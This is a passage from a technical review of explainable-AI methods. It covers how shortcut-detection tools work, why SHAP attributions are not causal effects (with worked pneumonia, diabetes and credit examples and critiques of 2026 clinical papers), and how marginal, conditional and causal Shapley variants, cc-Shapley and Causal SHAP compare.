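The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, and the tool clearly identified three of them. For the fourth, its output was only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the audio to investigate further. The tool never named one of these shortcuts for a classifier that hadn't learned it.

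Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but the test was small and mostly easy. It included six classifiers without a shortcut, and zero false alarms in six tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Five of the six were trained on recordings without the cue, and their explanations seem to come from such recordings too, so there was no laughter or speech for the tool to name. Only the dog classifier, which received clock sounds but didn't use them, tested the case in which the 2022 attribution maps did so badly. The tool also described clean applause with words like "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute these words to music that breaks off abruptly and to mistakes by the language models, but someone who didn't know which cue to expect would have had to investigate them.

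### Changing the suspected cue

Researchers can test any suspected cue that they can remove or add, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Two methods from August 2026 build such a test into the search.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts linked to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They compare three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the attribute, and a reference trained for the original task on data roughly balanced for the attribute. For each image, they divide each network's explanation map into a grid and rank the cells. They then remove whatever the reference network's ranking predicts from the other two rankings and correlate what is left. A high correlation means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same places for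 reasons the task doesn't account for.

They group images with similar patterns, because a single average map can hide a cue that appears in only some of the pictures. When they masked the regions linked to the task, classification got much worse, which suggests that those regions were correctly identified. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between groups of people. Because this changes two things at once, it can't show by itself that the shortcut regions were correctly identified. Someone also has to name the attribute in advance, so the method wouldn't have found the blue filler around the aeroplanes.

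*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) deals with text and doesn't use attributions. Its main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but a given model may not use the word.

They have a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that answers true or false for any text. Statistical tests discard patterns that don't go with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove it while keeping the correct answer the same, and a second language model checks the result. The effect is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label $y$:

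$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

A pattern counts as confirmed if this probability falls by more than a small threshold on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model. Both had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference. Neither model relied on one pattern with an odds ratio of about 10, so listing shortcuts by the strength of their correlation would have produced a false alarm for both models.

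For two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could check. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "awful" are part of what the task measures. The edits have to keep a bad review bad, so they may replace one negative word with another without changing the output. The result therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular wording, not that it ignores negative words.

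The edits aren't perfectly controlled either. In the paper's own audit, about 6% of them changed the correct answer. When several patterns occur in the same text, the rewriting removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The search also covers only patterns that someone can write as a short program, so it would miss cues such as writing style or topic, much as the attribution maps missed the blurred backgrounds.

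## Reading an attribution as a cause in the world

When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer to "horse". The tag caused that answer, but nobody would think it affects whether a horse is present. With medical or financial data, it is easier to mistake a feature that affects the model's output for a cause of the outcome being predicted, because features such as blood pressure and income do have effects in the world.

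### Two causal questions

Anyone who can run a model can find out what an input does to its output. They change the input, leave the rest alone and compare the results:

$$f(x_j', x_{-j}) - f(x_j, x_{-j})$$

The same patient's file goes through the model twice, so nothing else differs between the two runs. What a variable does to the outcome in the world is a different quantity:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j')] - E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)]$$

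The model $f$ doesn't appear here, and nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under two different conditions. A model trained on observations estimates only the average outcome among people who happen to have certain values. For example, slow walking may go with dementia because inactivity harms the brain, because early brain damage slows people down, or because ageing does both. All three possibilities can produce the same data, and therefore the same model and the same attribution scores.

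CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes how a clinician might confuse the two questions. A system flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the main factor. The clinician concludes that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. This is plausible, but the conclusion comes from the clinician's medical knowledge, because the tool's output indicates only that the model used the reading.

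The model may also have used something irrelevant. CHAI shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancerous. An explanation tool called ReX looks for parts of an image that are enough to produce the model's classification. In this scan, it highlighted the patient's eyeball, which caused the model's answer but did not cause the tumour.

CHAI calls ReX causal and warns against any causal interpretation of SHAP or LIME. That warning is sound for causes in the world, but it is too broad when the question is what causes the model's output. The version of SHAP that treats features as independent replaces some inputs and runs the model again, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a hard intervention. Its scores average the results of real experiments on the model, though that average can be a poor guide to the one change a user cares about.

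### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of these models, a set of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, as Rich Caruana and others recounted in 2015. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated patients with asthma so intensively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

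Suppose, for example, that with ordinary care, 10% of patients without asthma die and 20% of patients with asthma die, and that intensive care cuts either risk to a quarter. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, the records show that 5% of patients with asthma died and 10% of the others did. If one patient in ten has asthma, the average risk is 9.5%. In a model that uses only this feature, SHAP then gives asthma a score of −4.5 percentage points.

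That score correctly describes both the model and the records. But the prediction was accurate only under the care these patients were receiving, so a hospital that sends them home because they look safe raises their risk from 5% to 20%.

Intensive care is a step on the path from asthma to death, so it doesn't confound the two, although people often call this example confounding. Confounding does arise when someone uses the same records to judge the treatment. Asthma is then the confounder, because it makes both intensive care and death more likely. Patients in intensive care die half as often as the others (5% against 10%), so the treatment seems to halve the risk, when it really divides it by four.

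Strong confounding can reverse the sign of an attribution. If 60% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care but 15% die in intensive care, the treatment saves lives. But if fewer than 15% of untreated patients die, a model with the treatment as its only input would predict a higher risk for treated patients. SHAP would then reflect the model accurately and still give the treatment a score that makes it look harmful.

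The asthma rule was readable without a post-hoc method, so these methods aren't the source of the problem. Caruana and others used the case to argue for models that doctors can inspect and correct. A negative attribution score for asthma could also have struck a doctor as odd. In either case, the doctor has to know how hospitals treat asthma to work out what went wrong.

### Breakfast and diabetes

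Asthma did affect survival, through the care it triggered. A feature can also get a large score when it has no effect on the outcome at all, as in the breakfast example of Martin and Haufe, where the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

with $C$ the carbohydrate in grams, $Y$ equal to 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they ate. Bayes' rule turns a reading and a breakfast into the odds of diabetes:

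$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid G, C)}{P(Y=0 \mid G, C)} = \frac{0.15}{0.85} \, \exp\big(0.4\,(G - 85 - 0.4\,C) - 8\big)$$

After a breakfast with 20 g of carbohydrate, we would expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. A reading of 125 is much closer to 133. The exponential is about 122, which gives odds of about 21 to 1 in favor of diabetes, or a probability of 96%. The table repeats the calculation for larger breakfasts.

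| Carbohydrate | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 96% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 3% |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.006% |

The high glucose reading is a collider here because both diabetes and a bigger breakfast can cause it. The bigger breakfast therefore makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes, but it doesn't protect anyone from the disease.

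An ordinary logistic regression trained on enough of this data would learn the following log-odds:

$$-9.73 + 0.4\,(G - 85) - 0.16\,C$$

The average patient eats 60 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 115. For the patient with a reading of 125 after 20 g, SHAP with independent features gives +4 to glucose and +6.4 to carbohydrate, so in this explanation the small breakfast is the main reason for predicting diabetes. Martin and Haufe used the version of SHAP that keeps correlations, and a large breakfast still came out as evidence against diabetes. They point out that a feature that really lowers the risk can also get a negative score, so the chart alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

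We can see the difference by following what happens when this patient acts on the score.

| Action | New reading | Model's probability of diabetes | Effect on diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 96% | none |
| Writes 100 g on the form instead of 20 g | 125 | 0.006% | none |
| Really eats 80 g more before the test | 157 | 96% | none |
| Takes a drug that only lowers the reading by 40 | 85 | 0.0002% | none |

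The false entry on the form changes the model's answer completely, but eating more carbohydrate doesn't change it, because the reading rises too and exactly cancels the effect. Sarpong and Commey call the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside a causal feature effect. For carbohydrate this effect is zero, although the model's weight on carbohydrate is not. They call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

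This model classifies 98.5% of patients correctly, but neither of its inputs causes diabetes in the example. Glucose is an effect of the disease, and carbohydrate is a suppressor, like the laboratory temperature in the lung example. Martin and Haufe regard suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. The Shapley variant they propose requires a causal graph and gives carbohydrate no importance.

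Leaving glucose out of the model doesn't always help, because data collection can also select on a collider. Suppose a clinic sees only patients whose glucose reading was above 125. Among those who ate 20 g at breakfast, 99.5% have diabetes, because a healthy person almost never gets such a reading after so little food. Among those who ate 100 g, only 26% do. A model trained on the clinic's records would learn that large breakfasts go with less diabetes, even if glucose isn't one of its inputs.

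### Advice on what to change

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to get a different decision from a model, such as a loan after a refusal. The advice usually comes from an attribution or a counterfactual explanation, and it can fail because people can rarely change one feature at a time.

Suppose that in the credit score $2a + b$, $a$ is monthly income in thousands and $b$ is years in the current job, and that the lender approves scores of 9 or more. The applicant at $a = 3$, $b = 1$ scores 7 and is refused. The gradient shows that another thousand a month would add 2 points, which is just enough, so he moves to a better-paid job. His income rises to 4, but his years in the job fall to 0, so his new score is 8 and he is refused again. A pay rise in his old job would have brought his score to 9, because $b$ would have stayed at 1.

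Amir-Hossein Karimi and others argued in 2021 that recourse should therefore recommend actions instead of target values for features, and that determining an action's effects requires a causal model. Martin and Haufe note that work of this kind is mostly about making counterfactuals consistent with the real world and doesn't discuss suppression. A recourse system that treated the diabetes model's weights as causal effects could still recommend eating a larger breakfast.

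Advice based on an explanation can also improve the score without improving the outcome. Suppose 5% of borrowers with a landline default and 15% of the others do, because people with settled homes default less and are more likely to have a landline. The lender earns 10 on a loan of 100 that is repaid and loses 100 on a default, so it expects to gain 4.5 on a borrower with a landline and lose 6.5 on one without. An applicant who learns from an explanation that a landline raises the score installs one and gets the loan, but still has a 15% chance of default.

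The applicant is three times as likely to default as the lender believes, so the lender now loses money on a loan it expected to profit from. Once many applicants have done the same, a landline no longer predicts repayment. A retrained model will give it less weight, so later applicants will pay for a landline that doesn't help them.

An explanation that is faithful to the model can tell the applicant how to get the loan if he can change the feature by itself. But the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, which favoured such explanations, set features to their average values in the data. It therefore tested the effect of editing the application form rather than the effect of changing jobs.

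### Causal claims in clinical papers

Medical researchers now often publish SHAP charts with their prediction models. Three papers from 2026 state that SHAP doesn't show causes, but they differ in how closely they follow that warning.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, are the most careful. They predicted live births from 7,773 egg retrievals for fertility treatment, and female age and embryo quality had the highest average SHAP scores. Under the heading "Interpretability versus causality", they warn that a variable's high score isn't evidence that changing the variable would change the chance of a birth.

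The warning matters because their measure of embryo quality also depends on how many embryos were transferred. Grade 3 means that doctors transferred one high-quality embryo, and grade 5 means that they transferred two. The average SHAP score rises from 0.24 for grade 3 to 0.42 for grade 5. A doctor who read this rise as the benefit of better embryos would be wrong, because the two grades differ in the number of embryos, not their quality. The outcome also counts a twin birth the same as a single one, so the score doesn't reflect the extra risks of carrying twins.

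The model's other inputs include treatments, such as whether doctors transferred fresh or frozen embryos. Doctors choose treatments partly based on the patient's condition, as they did when they sent patients with asthma to intensive care. Scores for treatments are therefore especially likely to be confounded, and it is also especially tempting to read them as effects.

Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) are less consistent in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*. They predicted which of 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain, all treated without surgery, would be severely disabled or dead after three months. They write that SHAP "does not infer causality", but they do so in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". They also write that a higher score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, "played a protective role".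 A patient's level of consciousness largely reflects how much damage the bleeding has already done, so a higher score can predict recovery even if it has no protective effect.

They also drew a causal graph from medical knowledge and changed features of the scan in the model's input to see the effect on the predicted risk. They took large effects as support for the idea that uneven density in the blood clot carries independent information about recovery. The experiment shows that the model uses those features, but new data are needed to test whether the features carry such information about new patients.

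The pneumonia problem can arise even if nobody misreads a score, as the use Luo and colleagues propose for their model shows. They suggest that if other hospitals confirm the model's accuracy, patients with a low predicted risk might avoid long observation in intensive care. But the records describe patients who received the usual care, and some may have done well because staff were watching them. Tests in other hospitals wouldn't reveal this if those hospitals watch similar patients just as closely. It could be revealed by the trials Luo and colleagues call for, which would test whether decisions based on the model improve outcomes.

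Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, go furthest towards acting on the scores. Their model estimates the risk of cognitive decline from brain scans, walking tests, memory tests and other measurements. Rules then turn the prediction and the patient's top five SHAP features into advice. For example, if the model gives a probability above 0.6 to motoric cognitive risk syndrome and gait speed is among the top features, the advice is structured exercise and training that combines movement with mental tasks.

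Wang and colleagues state that gait speed is a predictor in their data, not a proven cause. They justify the advice to exercise with clinical guidelines and earlier studies, and doctors can override it. This is a reasonable defence of recommending exercise, but it doesn't explain why a SHAP ranking should help decide who gets the recommendation. If the guidelines support exercise for everyone with the syndrome, the diagnosis is enough. Limiting the advice to patients with a high score for gait speed would require evidence that they benefit more than the others.

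The ranking is also partly circular. Doctors diagnose this syndrome when a patient walks slowly and complains of memory problems, so a model that predicts it will rely on gait speed even if gait speed has no effect on the brain.

The system's suggestions agreed with doctors' decisions in 86.3% of past cases. This shows that the rules resemble current practice, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. A prospective study with 120 participants is under way. To establish causes, Wang and colleagues propose trials or Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic differences as a substitute for random assignment. In their conclusion, they call gait speed, hippocampal volume and a protein in the spinal fluid the "most significant risk factors", although they say earlier that these are not causal risk factors.

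These three papers show that a paper can include a disclaimer in one paragraph and still contain causal language, or decisions based on it, elsewhere. They can't show how common such claims are, which would require counting them in a random sample of papers that use SHAP.

### What people keep from a wrong explanation

A false explanation can also do harm after the decision it accompanied, if people learn from it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who had to identify the architectural style of buildings in photographs as Art Deco, Art Nouveau or Georgian.

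Participants classified six buildings by style alone, then twelve more, then a final six alone. For the middle twelve, they were split into four groups of 40, which got no AI support, the AI's answer, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect explanation. A language model wrote the explanations. An incorrect one might justify the right answer, "Georgian", with strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are typical of Art Deco.

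At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The table gives the averages from the study's 2024 preprint.

| AI support | Correct before | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.7% | 88% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
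| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The group without AI support scored 51.3% on the last six buildings and 57.2% for its descriptions.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations have a misinformation effect, which leaves people less able to do the task alone. The figures give only weak support for this. People who saw incorrect explanations still improved by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for each of the other two groups with AI support. On a test of six buildings, that difference is 0.15 of a building. The group with correct explanations scored highest on the final test, but it had started 6.7 points ahead of the group with incorrect ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between these two groups' final scores had a p-value of 0.085, and their improvements didn't differ significantly.

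The descriptions are better evidence that people kept the wrong reasons. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). The difference from the group with correct explanations was smaller and not significant. People may have learned to recognise the styles from the AI's correct answers, while the false reasons interfered with their understanding of each style.

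The participants received a reason for one classification and could mistake it for a fact about architecture, just as a clinician can mistake a SHAP score for a fact about a disease. But the participants' explanations were deliberately wrong sentences, whereas a SHAP score can be correct about the model and still mislead. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people draw causal conclusions from SHAP charts.

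*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on incorrect explanations measured how well people performed a task, not how well they understood the model. Changes in trust or reliance could therefore account for the results. In the architecture study, people's reported trust didn't predict how well they did afterwards, which is some evidence against this possibility. The 2026 paper also notes that these experiments used images, where people's intuition can make up for a poor explanation. Someone looking at a photograph can see that a façade has no strong vertical lines, but a clinician can't check a score for a blood test this way.

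## Correlated features and three versions of the Shapley value

A Shapley value depends on what the model outputs when only some features are known. The model can't run with missing inputs, so software has to fill them in, and Shapley's formula doesn't specify how. The usual methods agree when the features are unrelated, but when they are correlated, the choice of method can give almost half the credit for a prediction to a feature the model never uses.

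### Three rules for the unknown features

Let $S$ be the set of known features, with values $x_S$, and $\bar S$ the rest. All three versions average the model's output over possible values of the unknown features,

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

but they draw those values from different distributions:

$$\text{marginal: } P(X_{\bar S}) \qquad \text{conditional: } P(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S) \qquad \text{causal: } P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))$$

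The marginal rule draws the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known values are. Earlier sections described this version as SHAP with independent features. The conditional rule draws only from cases that match the known values. The causal rule draws the values the unknown features would take if someone had set the known ones from outside, so it needs a causal graph.

Suppose a model computes $f = X_1$ and ignores $X_2$. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). The model's output is then 1, and its average output is 0. If $X_1$ is added first, it raises the expected output to 1 and $X_2$ adds nothing.

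If $X_2$ comes first, the result depends on the rule. Under the marginal rule, $X_1$ still averages 0, so $X_2$ adds nothing and $X_1$ then adds 1. Under the conditional rule, $X_1$ averages 0.9 among cases with $X_2 = 1$, so $X_2$ adds 0.9 and $X_1$ then adds 0.1. Averaging over the two orders under the conditional rule gives $X_1$ a score of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and $X_2$ a score of (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45.

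Under the causal rule, the scores depend on why the features are correlated.

| Rule | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Causal, if $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Causal, if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if a hidden variable causes both | 1 | 0 |

All three causal structures can produce exactly the same data, so we couldn't find out which of the last three rows is right by collecting more of it.

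Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal rule in *Causal Shapley Values* and worked through this case in general. They split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change when the feature takes its value and the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the change that comes from the shift in that distribution. The 0.45 for $X_2$ is entirely indirect, because $X_2$ can affect the output only through $X_1$. Marginal scores contain only direct effects.

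### Impossible inputs

To compute the marginal scores, software runs the model with $X_2 = 1$ and values of $X_1$ drawn from the whole population. Among real cases with $X_2 = 1$, $X_1$ has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. More than a third of the drawn values lie over three standard deviations from that mean, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the real cases. With medical records, the same procedure can produce a patient who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms.

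Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argue that drawing values this way makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch objected to a similar practice in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019).

Training doesn't constrain what a model does with inputs unlike any it has seen. For example, if $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$ give the same output for every real case. At (1, 1), the marginal scores are (1, 0) for $f$ and (6, −5) for $g$, while the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for both.

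The scores of 6 and −5 are correct, and they show that $g$ would give badly wrong outputs if the two columns stopped matching. But they poorly explain why an ordinary patient got an output of 1.

Salih and colleagues suggest correcting the SHAP ranking afterwards, with a method that repeatedly removes the top feature, retrains the model and checks how the order of the other features changes. With data on 500 airline passengers, the method moved "ease of online booking" from 15th place in the SHAP ranking to 5th. The new ranking takes correlation into account, but it still starts from SHAP's results and partly describes the retrained models instead of the original.

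### The case for the marginal rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule by separating a patient's real features from the numbers that someone types into the program. Typing in a different blood pressure doesn't change the number typed in for age. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution:

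$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad X_{\bar S} \sim P(X_{\bar S})$$

This rule, called the marginal rule, requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because the only causal claim it relies on is that a program's inputs determine its output. The program can process an input even if that input could never describe a patient.

Janzing and colleagues use a binary feature and an exact copy of it to show the problem with the conditional rule. The model uses only the original, but the copy gets a score of 1/4 or −1/4 because learning its value changes $v$. This is consistent with the theorem that a feature that contributes nothing has a Shapley value of zero, since the theorem is about contributions to $v$, not $f$.

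Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule. They warn against changing the software to follow the conditional definition more closely, as Kjersti Aas and others had proposed for correlated features. Partly because of this argument, people now also call marginal scores "interventional", which is easy to misread as a claim about interventions on patients.

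Their argument is convincing for claims about the model. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional score of 0.45 is a false positive if someone takes it to mean that the model reads $X_2$. The score is correct as a measure of what $X_2$ tells us about the output, because a person who knows only that $X_2 = 1$ should expect an output of 0.9.

### A mild day in winter

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal scores leave out part of what people want explained. They describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature but in effect uses only temperature. Marginal scores explain its predictions for a 13 °C winter day and a 13 °C autumn day in the same way, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

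An invented example shows how the versions differ. A model predicts 100 rentals per degree Celsius. The average temperature is 12 °C over the year, 5 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn. For a 13 °C day in either season, the model predicts 1,300 rentals, which is 100 above its average prediction for the year.

| Version | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
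|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Causal | −350 | +450 | +150 | −50 |
| Asymmetric | −700 | +800 | +300 | −200 |

Christopher Frye and others proposed the asymmetric version in 2020. It uses the conditional rule but allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, so season always comes first and gets all the credit for its effect on temperature. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the causal and asymmetric versions may depend on the context. Some theories hold that people judge causes by imagining many possible orders of events, while others hold that they mostly blame the root cause.

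The asymmetric version can give misleading scores when no known order applies. If a hidden variable causes both features in the example $f = X_1$, the asymmetric version still gives $X_2$ a score of 0.45. Adding a causal link of zero strength can also change the scores. In the example with two coins, where the outcome is 1 if they differ, each coin normally gets 0.25. If someone declares that the first coin comes before the second, the scores change to 0 and 0.5, even though the first coin has no effect on the second.

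### What a score of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues point out that Shapley's theorem guarantees a zero for any feature that never changes $v$, but not the converse. Many people still read a zero as proof that a feature doesn't matter. The guarantee's meaning depends on the rule, and it is more useful for interpreting nonzero scores, because a nonzero score means the feature sometimes changes $v$.

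| Rule | The score must be zero if | An exact non-zero score therefore shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the model never reads the feature | the model reads it |
| Conditional | learning the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else is known | it carries information about the output, at least in some contexts |
| Causal | setting the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else someone has set | setting it can change the expected output, if the causal graph is right |

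The words "whatever else" are needed because setting only one of the two coins does not change the average outcome, yet both coins get nonzero Shapley values.

A feature can also get a score of zero because its effects cancel. Suppose that $X_2$ causes $X_1$, with the same correlation of 0.9, and the model is $f = x_1 - 0.45\,x_2$. At (1, 1), setting $X_2$ first raises the expected output by 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and setting it after $X_1$ lowers it by 0.45. The causal score for $X_2$ is the average of these two changes, which is zero. The marginal score is −0.45.

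The contributions averaged in a marginal score can also cancel. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2$. At (1, 1), $X_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its score is zero. But changing $X_1$ to −1 would move the output from −1 to +1. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellations are common, but they know of no general condition that rules them out for causal Shapley values.

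They also describe a case where a non-zero score misleads. In a causal chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, knowing $X_1$ doesn't improve a prediction of $Y$ once $X_3$ is known. A Shapley value based on prediction error still gives $X_1$ a non-zero score, because $X_1$ can improve the prediction when $X_3$ is missing. A developer who used this score to decide which inputs to drop from the full model would wrongly keep $X_1$.

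### cc-Shapley explains the target

The three rules all explain the output of the model. Martin and Haufe wanted scores that describe the target $Y$ itself, without the false association that made a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes. Their method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), replaces the difference in the Shapley formula with

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

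This version of the Shapley value treats $X_j$ as observed but sets the other features in $S$, its context, by intervention. Setting the glucose reading this way stops its causes from affecting it, so it no longer makes breakfast and diabetes correlate. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the target in the causal graph gets a score of zero.

For the patient with a reading of 125 after 20 g of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is 96%, about 81 percentage points above average. The next table gives the scores in percentage points.

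| Version | Glucose | Carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 36 | 44 |
| Causal | 44 | 37 |
| cc-Shapley | 36 | 0 |

The causal rule fails to remove carbohydrate because the rule explains the model, and changing carbohydrate while holding glucose fixed changes the model's output. Martin and Haufe report the same problem. They also find that two other causal methods, which count only causes of the target, give zero to both features, so these methods can't show that glucose is useful for diagnosis.

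A modified asymmetric version does handle the breakfast example. But it gives $X$ credit in the chain $X \to M \to Y$ and none in the reverse chain $Y \to M \to X$, although $X$ carries information about $Y$ in both.

The cc-Shapley scores add up to 36 points, not 81, so they can't be read as parts of the prediction. They also don't identify causes. Glucose gets 36 points although it is an effect of the disease, and the watermark in the lung example would get full credit because it is associated with severity.

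Martin and Haufe tested the method in three settings. They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and measured how the weight of one feature changed when a second feature became its context. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the weight a lot, but intervening on it left the weight almost unchanged. The method learned the graph from the data using an algorithm designed for linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed. The simulated data met both conditions, so this was a favourable test.

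They next simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises from about 12% at a body mass index of 25 to 27% at 35. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for a high index, wrongly marking it as evidence against diabetes. This happened because a high index also raises the two blood-sugar measurements in the model, so high readings are weaker evidence of diabetes when the index is high. The cc-Shapley values for a high index were correctly positive.

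The last test used real protein measurements. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target, but its Shapley values were mixed or negative. cc-Shapley kept the association positive. Nobody knows the correct scores here, and agreement with the association between a single feature and the target is an odd standard for a method meant to go beyond such associations. Martin and Haufe also computed the scores on cases simulated from a fitted causal model that used the same graph as cc-Shapley, so the test couldn't have revealed an error in the graph.

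The method is also slow, because it trains two models for every combination of a feature and a context. With 20 features, there are more than ten million combinations.

### Causal SHAP learns the graph

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to do without a graph from experts. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the graph.** The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once some of the others are known, then adds arrows where the data determine their direction.
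2. **Estimate the strengths.** Another algorithm estimates how strongly each feature affects the target along the arrows, allowing for the different graphs that fit the data.
3. **Compute the scores.** The method uses the causal rule with this graph, multiplies each score by the feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

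In one simulation, smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drink, but coffee doesn't affect the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the right graph.

| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 5.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| SHAP with independent features | 3.95 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |

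Causal SHAP came closest to the reference scores. (Five of the six errors that the paper labels as root mean squared errors are sums of squared errors, but this doesn't change the ranking.) However, the reference scores come from SHAP on a reduced set of features without coffee, so they don't describe the model that the other rows explain. If that model uses coffee, as the marginal score of 1.82 suggests, someone who enters the wrong amount of coffee will get a different prediction. Causal SHAP's score of zero for coffee is correct about the causes of cancer, but it would be a false negative attribution for the model and would hide why the prediction changed.

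A second simulation had the same problem with its reference scores. Causal SHAP again came closest to them, but it scored sleep duration at 2.24 when the reference was 3.64.

On real data, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.6271 and 0.6263. The results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these leads are too small to show that Causal SHAP is better. Features that predict the disease also score well on this test whether or not they cause it, so the test can't show that a method has found causes.

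### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Both methods assume that no hidden variable affects the ones in the graph, and cc-Shapley also assumes that the graph is correct. The breakfast example shows how much the cc-Shapley score depends on the graph. In the correct graph, carbohydrate and diabetes both point to glucose. The table gives the score for 20 g of carbohydrate in graphs with different arrows.

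| Graph | Score for carbohydrate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Carbohydrate → glucose ← diabetes (correct) | 0 |
| Carbohydrate → glucose, and both → diabetes | +37 |
| Carbohydrate → glucose → diabetes | −5 |

A small breakfast again looks like strong evidence for diabetes when the causal graph has arrows from both features to the disease, and like weak evidence against it when the graph is the chain. The chain gives a wrong answer because cc-Shapley fits each variable to its supposed causes and then simulates patients from the fitted model. In the simulated data, the rate of diabetes rises from about 5% after 20 g of carbohydrate to 29% after 100 g, although the true rate is 15% for both.

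A simple check would rule out the chain, since it implies that carbohydrate and diabetes correlate, and in the data they don't. Other mistakes can't be detected from the data. In the example with $f = X_1$, every possible arrow between the two features fits the data equally well.

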